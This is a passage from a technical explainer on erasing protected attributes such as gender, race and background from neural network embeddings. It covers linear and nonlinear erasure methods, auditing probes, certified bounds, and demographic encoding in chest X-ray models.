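3. Undo the whitening for this part and subtract it from the original vector.

In symbols, for a vector x,

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which undoes the whitening, and P is the projection onto the directions that covary with Z after whitening. For a two-valued attribute there is only one such direction. If δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors is invertible, the formula becomes

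r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is the score of a linear probe whose weights, Σ⁻¹δ, point in the direction that best predicts the attribute by least squares. LEACE uses this probe to estimate the attribute from the vector, then subtracts the score times the difference between the group means. The score averages 1 − p in the group with Z = 1 and −p in the other, so both groups end up with the mean μ.

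An example from Belrose and colleagues shows why the whitening helps. R₁ is +1 or −1 at random. R₂ equals R₁ + 1 when the attribute Z is 1 and R₁ − 1 when Z is 0. Only R₂ covaries with Z, so an obvious way to erase Z is to set R₂ to zero.

| Z | Original vector | R₂ set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
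| 0 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods erase the attribute completely here, but the average squared change is 2 when R₂ is set to zero and 1 with LEACE. The change is smaller with LEACE because it keeps the part of R₂ that comes from R₁, which is unrelated to Z.

The difference in dimensions removed is much larger in real networks. Belrose and colleagues tried both methods of erasing part of speech, which had 18 categories, from BERT's vectors. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

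On the biographies, a logistic regression trained to predict gender from BERT's vectors did no better than chance after LEACE. Accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, which reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. As with INLP, a likely reason is that the vectors for men and women in the same profession can still differ, here in their averages, and the refitted classifier can use those differences.

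The guarantee is also limited in practice, because nobody knows the true group means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applies LEACE to embeddings of images, including chest X-rays, points out that LEACE equalises the means only on the data used to fit it. On those data, a fully trained logistic regression must give everyone the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. An auditor learns nothing from that result and has to test the eraser on people whose data were not used to fit it.

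### Differences that remain when the means are equal

Two groups can have the same mean but different distributions. Suppose each group has two independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero. The variances are 4 and 1 in group A, and 1 and 4 in group B. When plotted, group A forms a horizontal ellipse and group B a vertical one, with the same centre.

Because the two groups have equal means, the best logistic regression sets its weights to zero and performs at chance, and LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged. But x₁ tends to be farther from zero in group A, and x₂ in group B, so the rule "guess A if |x₁| is greater than |x₂|" is right about 70.5% of the time.

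This figure follows from writing a vector from group A as (2u, v), where u and v are independent with a variance of 1. The rule is right when |v| is less than 2|u|. The direction of (u, v) is equally likely to be anywhere on a circle, and the condition holds for directions within arctan 2, or 63.4 degrees, of the horizontal axis, so the probability is 63.4/90, or 0.705. Group B gives the same figure by symmetry. No classifier can do better, since the rule always picks the group in which the vector is more probable. By Fano's inequality, the vectors carry at least 0.12 bits about the group, even though linear V-information is zero.

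In a long vector, a nonlinear classifier can combine many differences of this kind. With ten independent pairs of such coordinates, a classifier that compares the sum of the squared first coordinates with the sum of the squared second coordinates is right 98% of the time. The linear probe remains at chance however many pairs there are.

A straight line can still do better than chance in this example if the measure is accuracy. The rule "guess A if x₁ is greater than 1.36" is right 58% of the time when the groups are the same size. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, a line classifies three of the four points correctly. Neither case contradicts the theorem, because accuracy does not correspond to a convex loss. The error of a yes-or-no rule jumps from 1 to 0 when the score crosses the threshold and is flat on either side, so Jensen's inequality does not apply.

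The two measures can give very different results. For example, a score could be +1 for 99% of women and −99 for the other 1%, and −1 for 99% of men and +99 for the other 1%. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression on this score gains nothing in log-loss. Yet the sign of the score identifies a person's sex with 99% accuracy, and the score's AUROC is 0.98. Real embeddings are unlikely to be this lopsided, but the example supports a warning by He and colleagues that a linear score can be informative under AUROC even when the group means are equal.

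This matters for fairness because most decisions use a cut-off. Belrose and colleagues also prove that two groups have equal means exactly when every linear predictor has the same average output for both, which they call statistical parity. But groups with the same average score can pass a cut-off at different rates. In the example above, an employer who hired everyone with a positive score would hire 99% of the women and 1% of the men.

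A guarantee about decisions has to start from a limit on accuracy instead. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove one for groups of equal size. If no linear classifier can guess the attribute with more than 52% accuracy, then the acceptance rates of any linear yes-or-no decision differ between the groups by at most four percentage points. This holds because the decision could also be used to guess the attribute. If it accepts 60% of women and 50% of men, guessing that accepted people are women and rejected people are men is right 55% of the time.

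### Recovering the attribute from a multiclass classifier

The refitted profession classifier raises the more general question of whether a linear classifier trained on erased vectors can bring the attribute back. Ravfogel and colleagues study this with a condition they call log-linear guardedness. A representation is log-linearly guarded if the V-information about the attribute is below some small ε when V contains only log-linear models, such as logistic regression. They then imagine someone who sees only the predictions of a second log-linear model, trained on the guarded vectors for another purpose.

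If that model has two possible outputs, its predictions are safe, because someone who sees a yes or a no can only use it as a guess about the attribute, reverse it or ignore it. Each of these is a linear rule applied to the vector, and guardedness already limits how well linear rules can predict the attribute. The formal proof covers models whose probabilities take only two values, one on each side of the threshold.

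The argument fails when there are more than two outputs. Earlier papers, including the one that introduced INLP, had assumed that a linear layer on top of guarded vectors could not use the attribute. This is true of the layer's raw scores, but a multiclass model then turns those scores into probabilities with the softmax function and picks the most probable class. Picking the class is the nonlinear step that recovered the attribute in the earlier example with one cluster in each quadrant.

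In that example, the four classes can have weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A vector at (2, 1) gets scores of 3, −1, −3 and 1, so the model picks the first class, which stands for the upper right quadrant. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that whenever flat boundaries can divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the attribute, some multiclass model has predictions that reveal almost the full bit.

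They tested this on BERT's vectors for the biographies. They erased gender with a projection trained against a linear adversary. Log-linear models could then predict gender at most two percentage points more accurately than always guessing the larger group. When they trained ordinary classifiers to tell two professions apart, the predictions revealed little about gender. They then trained a multiclass model and a gender classifier together, so that the first model's labels would reveal as much about gender as possible. With only four to eight labels, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly.

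These labels were optimized to leak gender and were not professions, so the experiment does not establish that a normal 28-way profession classifier would leak as much. The two models together amount to a neural network with four to eight hidden units. In effect, a very small nonlinear probe can read gender from vectors on which a linear probe is close to chance. Anyone who builds a multiclass system on erased vectors should therefore test both the vectors and the system's outputs for the attribute.

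### Erasing the background from bird pictures

A neural network can compute many more functions of a vector than a softmax classifier can, because it has several nonlinear layers. Erasing an attribute at one layer may therefore not keep it out of later layers.

Belrose and colleagues dealt with this by applying LEACE at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the erasers in order, from the first layer to the last, since each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. When they scrubbed part of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses linearly readable information about grammar, or about something closely correlated with it. But the model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers left open whether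 a network trained under such erasure would learn to store the attribute in a completely nonlinear form.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an erased feature survived in nonlinear form while the network was training. The feature was the background of a picture, not a protected attribute, but someone trying to erase patients' sex from an image model would face the same problem.

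They used Waterbirds, a benchmark that places photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water and tests whether a model can tell landbirds from waterbirds. In their version, all 2,066 training pictures showed waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, so a network could classify them from the background alone. Each of the 256 birds in the test set appeared once on each background. The network was DINOv2, a general-purpose image model that represents a picture as a vector of 384 coordinates.

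The researchers applied LEACE at layer 9 to erase the background and left all of the network's weights trainable. They then tested how well different probes could tell land from water at that layer.

| Probe at layer 9 | AUROC for the background |
|---|---|
| Direction found before training | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | above 0.98 |

Within two layers, both linear readouts worked again. The original direction and a refitted linear probe could once more tell the two backgrounds apart.

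The refitted probe's score of 0.59 is slightly above chance. With 256 pictures in each group, the standard deviation at chance is about 0.026, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the difference, although the formula assumes independent pictures and these came in pairs. LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, so a small difference in means can remain in new pictures. Someone who tested only linear probes at layer 9 would have wrongly concluded that the background was almost gone. INLP would have led to the same mistake, since it also brought the original direction to chance at this layer while a nonlinear probe could still recover the background.

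Fel and colleagues attribute the result to the shapes of the two groups. LEACE had given land and water pictures the same mean, but their covariances still had different orientations, like the two ellipses in the Gaussian example. A nonlinear probe given only the two directions with the most variance reached an AUROC of 0.842. A nonlinear probe trained before the intervention also stayed above 0.98, which suggests that the network's code for the background was not entirely new.

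The nonlinear probe's score is the most direct evidence that the edited layer still contained information about the background. The linear probe's success at a later layer is harder to interpret on its own, because later layers of a transformer also use the vectors for other parts of the picture. But it shows that a linear probe can fail at one layer and succeed at another only two layers away.

### How a ReLU layer restores linear readability

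Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. ReLU alone can turn a difference in variance into a difference in means.

Take a normally distributed number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. After ReLU, half of its values are zero and the other half average about 0.8σ, so the overall mean is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The mean now depends on how spread out the number was. For the two Gaussian groups, the means change as follows:

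| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

By the equal-means theorem, a linear probe could not beat a constant prediction before this step but can after it. If the layer also computes ReLU(−x₁) and ReLU(−x₂), a linear probe can do as well as any classifier. Since ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) = |x₁|, a weighted sum of the four outputs gives |x₁| − |x₂|, whose sign is the rule that is right 70.5% of the time.

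The same method works when the groups differ only in how their coordinates are correlated. Rotating the two ellipses by 45 degrees gives every coordinate a variance of 2.5 in both groups, with a correlation of 0.6 in the first group and −0.6 in the second. Applying ReLU to each coordinate then gives the same mean in both groups. But a network layer takes weighted sums before it applies ReLU, and the sum x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 8 in the first group and 2 in the second. After ReLU, its mean is 1.13 in the first group and 0.56 in the second. Smoother activation functions have a similar effect, because their average output also depends on the spread of the input.

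The ReLU layer makes information about the group that is already in its input accessible both to a linear probe and to the linear layer that produces the network's final decision.

An eraser could prevent this by also matching the groups' covariances, and *MANCE* (2026) adds such a step after LEACE. However, *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) warns that a simple quadratic version of LEACE can itself add information about the label to the vectors.

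## Erasure against nonlinear classifiers, and whether absence can be shown

Linear erasure barely affects many nonlinear classifiers. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to BERT's vectors for the biographies and then trained an MLP to predict gender. The MLP was 98.6% accurate, compared with 99.4% before erasure. Newer methods therefore try to make the vectors independent of the attribute, so that no classifier can predict it from them. The main example here is Obliviator, from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026).

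### Measuring nonlinear dependence

LEACE removes the covariance between the attribute and each coordinate of the vector. Obliviator tries to remove the covariance between the attribute and every smooth function of the vector. It measures what remains with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which for a sample of n people is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K is a table of how similar each pair of people's vectors are, usually measured by the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the vectors and σ sets the scale. L is the corresponding table for their attribute values, and multiplying by H subtracts averages. HSIC is large when people with similar vectors tend to have the same attribute value. With the Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero exactly when the vector and the attribute are independent.

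For a two-valued attribute, HSIC is proportional to

average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 0 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

In the two-coordinate example from the first section, a linear method has nothing to remove, but the expression above is positive for every σ. Two points with the same Z are either identical or √8 apart, and two points with different Z are always 2 apart, so the expression equals (1 − e^(−2/σ²))². This is about 0.75 when σ is 1 but only about 0.0004 when σ is 10, so a badly chosen scale can make a strong dependence look negligible.

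Earlier kernel methods mapped the vectors into a nonlinear feature space and erased the attribute linearly there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space.

### Obliviator's gradual procedure

A representation that gave everyone the same vector would have an HSIC of zero, so the method also needs a reason to keep other information. Each round has two steps:

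1. A small neural network transforms the vectors. Its training lowers their HSIC with the attribute and raises their HSIC with the original vectors, the previous round's vectors and, if available, the task labels.
2. The method finds functions of the network's output that have no covariance with the attribute but covary strongly with the information worth keeping. The values of these functions become the vectors for the next round.

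When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network instead, attribute accuracy fell at first but levelled off before reaching chance.

They tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two sets of tweets, with dialect as a proxy for race. After each round, they trained new attackers to predict the attribute and a classifier to perform the main task, then plotted task accuracy against attribute accuracy. The ten attackers were seven support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, each with different settings, and three MLPs with two hidden layers, each trained from a different random start. The curves show the highest attribute accuracy that any of the ten reached.

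Obliviator reduced the attackers' accuracy to near chance on all three datasets. With BERT fine-tuned for the main task, the best competing method left their accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance. Erasure slowed as accuracy approached chance. On BERT's original biography vectors, without profession labels, reducing gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

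### The cost in task accuracy

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, compared Obliviator with their own encoder–decoder method on the same biographies. The last three rows of the table give their figures for comparison with those of Saillenfest and Lemberger, whose method is called LEOPARD.

| Method | Gender accuracy of a nonlinear attacker | Profession accuracy |
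|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the largest group | 53.5% | 33.5% |
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder–decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different attackers. Simai and colleagues also trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

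Nonlinear erasure can improve fairness more than linear erasure does. With BERT's vectors, Obliviator reduced the typical gap between men and women in the profession classifier from 0.157 to 0.046, whereas the classifier refitted after LEACE still had a gap of 0.158.

Erasing an attribute lowers task accuracy much more when the attribute and the task are strongly correlated. On tweets with equal numbers from each group in both sentiment classes, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5% as Obliviator reduced the accuracy of race prediction to 55%. When one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

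Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced task accuracy much less on DeepSeek's vectors than on BERT's, and suggest that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. Some loss is unavoidable for any model, however. In the earlier example, there are equal numbers of nurses and engineers; 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the engineers are men. If a representation is independent of sex, a classifier that uses it must predict "nurse" for the same share a of women and men. For a between 0.2 and 0.8, it can correctly classify at most a + 0.2 of the women and 1.2 − a of the men, which averages 70%. Accuracy is lower for other values of a, so no method can keep profession accuracy above 70% in this population while fully erasing sex.

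### Density matching and the encoder–decoder

LEOPARD projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the two groups' distributions match as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch with the same within-group and between-group comparison used in HSIC. Because the projection is linear, LEOPARD can only delete whole directions. LEACE removes one of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase gender linearly, while LEOPARD had to remove 618, leaving 150, to lower an MLP's accuracy at predicting gender to 55.9%. With 500 dimensions left, the MLP was still 79.7% accurate.

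The version of LEOPARD in the table applies LEACE first, so it keeps LEACE's guarantee against linear probes. It has no guarantee against nonlinear probes, and Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it only with MLPs from a standard software library, trained for at most 20 passes through the data.

In the method of Simai and colleagues, an encoder turns the vector R into a code E. A decoder then estimates R from E and the person's attribute Z. Since the decoder receives Z separately, E does not need to contain it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between E and Z.

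They prove that if E is independent of Z and the decoder rebuilds R perfectly, the code keeps as much information about R as any code independent of Z could. Because E is a function of R,

I(R;E) = I(Z;E) + I(R;E|Z) = I(Z;E) + H(R|Z) − H(R|E,Z)

Independence makes the first term zero and perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, which leaves H(R|Z), the maximum.

The theorem assumes independence, so it cannot show that training has removed the attribute from a code. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not satisfy either condition. They also assume that everything else in the vector is independent of the attribute, which is false for the nurses and engineers.

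The tests included MLPs with four and five hidden layers, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. On the tweets labelled for mentions of other users, where chance was 50.1%, the MLP with four hidden layers reached 52.9% and the support vector machine 56.0%. The nearest-neighbour classifier, the simplest of these, scored highest at 57.3%.

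They also tested for dependence without a classifier. A permutation test compares the HSIC of the real data with its values after shuffling the attribute labels. They ran it on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets from the same dataset:

| Tweets per sample | Samples in which the test detected dependence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 |

If the codes had been independent of race, the test would have falsely detected dependence in about one sample in 20, regardless of sample size. An auditor with only 1,000 tweets would have detected no dependence, even though the codes still contained a weak signal of race.

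### Why failed probes cannot prove absence

Suppose an auditor has tried m yes-or-no classifiers and all of them failed to predict sex. Together they divide the space of vectors into at most 2^m regions, and each classifier gives the same answer throughout a region. In a population where half the people in every region are women, each classifier is right exactly 50% of the time, even though a person's exact position within a region could fully determine their sex. This holds for any finite m, so testing more classifiers and seeing them fail cannot rule out a population where the vector determines sex.

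Real embeddings are unlikely to be arranged this way, but probes also fail for more ordinary reasons. In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments, MLPs did no better than chance at predicting the attribute from vectors on which a support vector machine was about 80% accurate. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the MLPs did about as well as the support vector machine. The original vectors contained the information, but the MLPs had failed to learn how to use it.

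A nonlinear classifier can do worse than a linear one at recovering an attribute after erasure. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) removed 192 directions related to facial identity from the vectors of CLIP, an image model. They trained classifiers to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, and measured how many genuine pairs each accepted when only about one in 10,000 pairs of different people was wrongly accepted. The nonlinear classifier, an MLP, accepted almost no genuine pairs. But on one dataset, a linear classifier with 16 training images per person still accepted 13.0% of them, compared with 19.8% before the directions were removed. A large enough MLP can imitate a linear classifier, so the MLP's failure was not evidence that identity information was gone. George and colleagues also say that the MLP result does not certify erasure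 against nonlinear classifiers.

An attribute can also be easy to recover with the right method but very hard to detect with others. Let R be 768 random signs, and let Z depend on whether an even or odd number of a particular 40 of them are negative. Any 39 of those signs are independent of Z, so gradient descent gives a network almost no information about which signs matter. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of typical width is positive but smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far too small to detect. Yet about 800 examples are enough to find the 40 signs by solving linear equations modulo 2.

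### Independence by construction

An auditor can sometimes rule out that a representation encodes an attribute by looking at how the representation was made. Suppose a system replaces each person's vector, with probability 90%, by one drawn at random from a fixed pool. If the two groups are the same size, any classifier will be right half the time on the replaced vectors and at best every time on the rest, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%. This bound requires no probes, but the replacement discards most of the useful information.

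Another option is to replace a number, such as a test score, with the person's percentile within their own group. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, so the new number is independent of the attribute. This requires knowing everyone's attribute, and it guarantees independence only for each number separately. Two percentiles together can still reveal the group if they rise together in one group but move in opposite directions in the other.

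### A bound on every possible classifier

If a representation can take only a few values, an auditor can work out the accuracy of the best possible classifier. Call each value a cell. A classifier sees only the cell, so it can do no better than guess the larger group in each one:

best possible accuracy = sum over cells of the larger group's probability

Suppose there are four cells and equal numbers of women and men:

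| Cell | Women | Men | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 55% |

No classifier of any kind can identify sex from these cells with more than 55% accuracy, so acceptance rates for women and men can differ by at most 2 × 55 − 100 = 10 percentage points in any yes-or-no decision based on the cells.

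In practice the auditor has to estimate the percentages from a sample. With k cells there are 2^k ways to assign a guess to every cell. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, can cover all of them at once. With 95% confidence, the best possible accuracy is at most

best accuracy in the sample + √(ln(2^k / 0.05) / 2n)

If the sample shows exactly the percentages in the table, the upper bound is 60.4% with 1,000 people, 56.7% with 10,000 and 55.5% with 100,000.

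More cells make the bound much weaker. Suppose 10,000 people are spread evenly over 1,000 cells and the attribute is unrelated to the cells. By chance alone, the larger group makes up about 62% of the ten people in a typical cell. The formula adds 19 points, for a bound of 81%. With continuous vectors such as BERT's, almost every person has their own cell, and the bound is useless.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, build a representation with few enough cells for a useful certificate. They train a decision tree whose splitting rule favours leaves that predict the task label but contain a balanced mix of the protected groups. Everyone in a leaf then gets the same representation. Their certificate uses three separate sets of people:

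1. From the training set, they estimate the overall size of each group, with a margin of error.
2. From a validation set, they calculate an upper limit on each group's share of every cell, dividing the permitted chance of error among the cells.
3. From a test set, they estimate how common each cell is, then average the cells' limits and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The result holds with 95% confidence for every classifier, provided that later users come from the same population. On health data with age as the protected attribute, one representation allowed 79.3% accuracy on the main task. The measured difference in acceptance rates between the two age groups was 26.2 percentage points, and the certified maximum was 39.1. That maximum means that no classifier can guess the age group with a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, above 69.6%. Jovanović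 and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on this representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the certified limit.

The certificate can be much looser than this. When the researchers reused representations for other prediction tasks, one with a measured difference of at most 20 points had a certified maximum of 73. Larger samples gave tighter limits. The restriction to cells lowered the best accuracy on the main task by up to 1.5 points.

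### Equivalence tests for a stated class

For continuous vectors, an auditor can try to show the weaker claim that a stated class of classifiers cannot beat chance by more than a stated margin. An equivalence test suits this claim because it assumes that accuracy exceeds chance by more than the margin, and the auditor needs enough data to reject that assumption. With an ordinary significance test, which assumes that the attribute is absent, a small sample makes a null result more likely.

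An auditor might test whether a trained probe distinguishes two equal-sized groups with less than 52% accuracy. The probe passes if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is below 52%. If its true accuracy is 50%, the auditor needs about 3,900 test examples for an 80% chance of a pass. With 500 examples, the probe would usually fail.

Passing a test against one probe doesn't show that other classifiers in the same class would fail to recover the attribute, because one probe's result gives only a lower limit on the best classifier's performance. Training performance can give an upper limit. Training picks the classifier that fits the sample best, so the lowest possible training loss is, on average, no higher than the true loss of the best classifier in the class.

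For logistic regression this is practical, because log-loss is convex and software can find its minimum. If 768 coordinates contain no information about the attribute, overfitting to a sample of n people lowers the training loss by about 768/(2n) natural-log units. With 100,000 people that is 0.0055 bits, so an auditor might be able to show that linear V-information is below a margin of 0.01 bits.

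The upper limit is less reliable for neural networks because training may stop far from the best fit. Akbari and colleagues report that after full erasure, even the training accuracy of a five-layer MLP was close to chance. This is more informative than low test accuracy, since a flexible network can usually fit its training data. But their MLPs had also stayed at chance on vectors from which a support vector machine recovered the attribute, so a network's failure to fit the data does not prove that no network of that size could fit them.

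## Sex and race in chest X-ray embeddings

A chest X-ray scaled to 224 × 224 pixels has about 50,000 values, and a typical image network reduces it to a vector of 500 to 1,000 numbers. The theorem that text generators keep their whole input does not apply to these networks, so the vector might have lost information about the patient's sex or race.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On X-rays the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high on images from other hospitals. Radiologists generally believed they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a linear probe with three radiologists with over ten years' experience on 480 chest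 X-rays. The probe, which was applied to a foundation model (a general-purpose network that others adapt to their own tasks), predicted demographic attributes more accurately than the radiologists did.

Gichoya and colleagues found no simple explanation for how the networks predicted race. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 0.55. Using diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and combining age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. The networks still beat chance on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole.

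*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well but race poorly, and their limited success with race seemed to come from known confounders. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that the view an X-ray is taken from helps networks recognise race, and that they can recognise it from the distribution of grey levels alone. These findings concern the source of the information rather than whether it is present.

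The networks in the 2022 study learned from race labels. Their success shows that X-rays contain information about race, but a network trained for another purpose might still discard it.

### Six models and three kinds of probe

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) examined six models trained to match medical images with text. They split 8,950 images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, keeping all of a patient's images on the same side. They then trained a linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer and a nearest-neighbour classifier on each model's image vectors. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probe and the MLP.

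| Model | Sex, linear | Sex, MLP | Race, linear | Race, MLP | Age, linear | Age, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

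Some of the gaps are as large as those after linear erasure, even though nobody had tried to erase anything from these vectors. An auditor using only a linear probe could have concluded that MedCLIP barely encodes sex and that BioViL does not encode race.

Plots would have misled the auditor even more. Sourget and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to project the vectors onto the two directions with the most variance, then coloured the points by sex, race and age. They saw no clear pattern, even for MedImageInsight, although a linear probe could predict sex almost perfectly from its vectors. The directions with the most variance need not be the ones that separate the sexes. They also found that the differences between the groups' average vectors were small and spread over many coordinates. As with the debiased word embeddings, a linear probe can combine many weak signals into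 a strong one that does not appear in a PCA plot.

Sampling error is too small to explain the MedCLIP result. If a fifth of the images were in the test set and half of these showed women, the AUROC of a probe that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of 0.014. The race scores are less certain because some groups are small. For a group with 4% of the test images, roughly the share of Asian patients in MIMIC-CXR, the standard deviation would be 0.035, and repeated images of the same patients would increase it. BioViL's 0.45 is therefore probably chance. A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the MLP's advantage, since an MLP has more weights to fit and so usually needs more data than a linear probe.

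Poor training of the linear probe is harder to rule out. Sourget and colleagues tuned only its learning rate, and they describe no rescaling of the vectors. If the coordinates are very small or have very different scales, gradient descent can stop long before it reaches the best linear probe. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, standardised their vectors and found much smaller gaps. They trained both kinds of probe on the unedited vectors of two other models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and the MLP's largest advantage across sex, race and age was 0.074. An auditor could find out whether poor training explains MedCLIP's gap by fitting a logistic regression until its training loss stops falling.

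The nearest-neighbour classifier provides a partial check because it has no weights to train. For sex in MedCLIP, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the linear probe. In each of the other five models, it scored lower than the linear probe on sex. This suggests that MedCLIP arranges information about sex in an unusual way, but a better linear probe might still score above 0.59.

The linear probe beat the MLP in four cases: sex and age in MedImageInsight, and race and age in CXR-CLIP. A large enough MLP can reproduce any linear probe, so its lower scores must come from how it was fitted or from chance in the test set. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* found that logistic regression also predicted diagnoses and outcomes from MedImageInsight's vectors for chest CT scans slightly better than any MLP. When the information is encoded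 linearly, an MLP's extra flexibility mainly makes it easier to overfit.

The MLP scores are strong evidence that all six embeddings encode sex, race and age. The evidence that some of them encode these attributes nonlinearly is weaker, because it depends on how well the linear probes were trained.

### Sex after linear erasure

Askari and Golnari also tested what remains after erasure. They sampled 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, and used LEACE, which makes the groups' average vectors equal, to erase sex, race and age together. They then trained new probes to predict each attribute, with these AUROCs:

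| Model | Attribute | Linear, before | Linear, after | MLP, before | MLP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
| RAD-DINO | Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |

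In RAD-DINO, erasure barely reduced the MLP's performance on sex but reduced its performance on race and age much more, so the linear scores after erasure are a poor guide to what a nonlinear probe can still find. Race and age are close to each other in both linear and MLP scores, but sex differs greatly from them in both.

The linear probe's score of 0.683 for sex needs an explanation, because LEACE should have reduced it to 0.5. With this many patients, chance would move the score by only about 0.005. Askari and Golnari also fitted LEACE on all the patients, including those they later used to test the probes, so the score can't be explained by the usual problem of an eraser failing on new people.

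They suggest that this happened because they fitted LEACE on individual images, about three per patient, but trained the probes on each patient's average vector. A patient with many images counts many times when LEACE is fitted but only once when the probes are trained. Suppose that, in one coordinate, half of the women have three images with a value of +1 and the other half have one image with a value of −3. The average over the women's images is (3 × 1 − 3)/4 = 0. If every man's images have a value of 0, the two groups have equal means and LEACE does not change this coordinate. But if each woman is counted once, the women's average is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, and a linear probe on patient averages can use the difference. Averaging also removes some of the variation between images of the same person, which makes a small difference between groups easier to detect.

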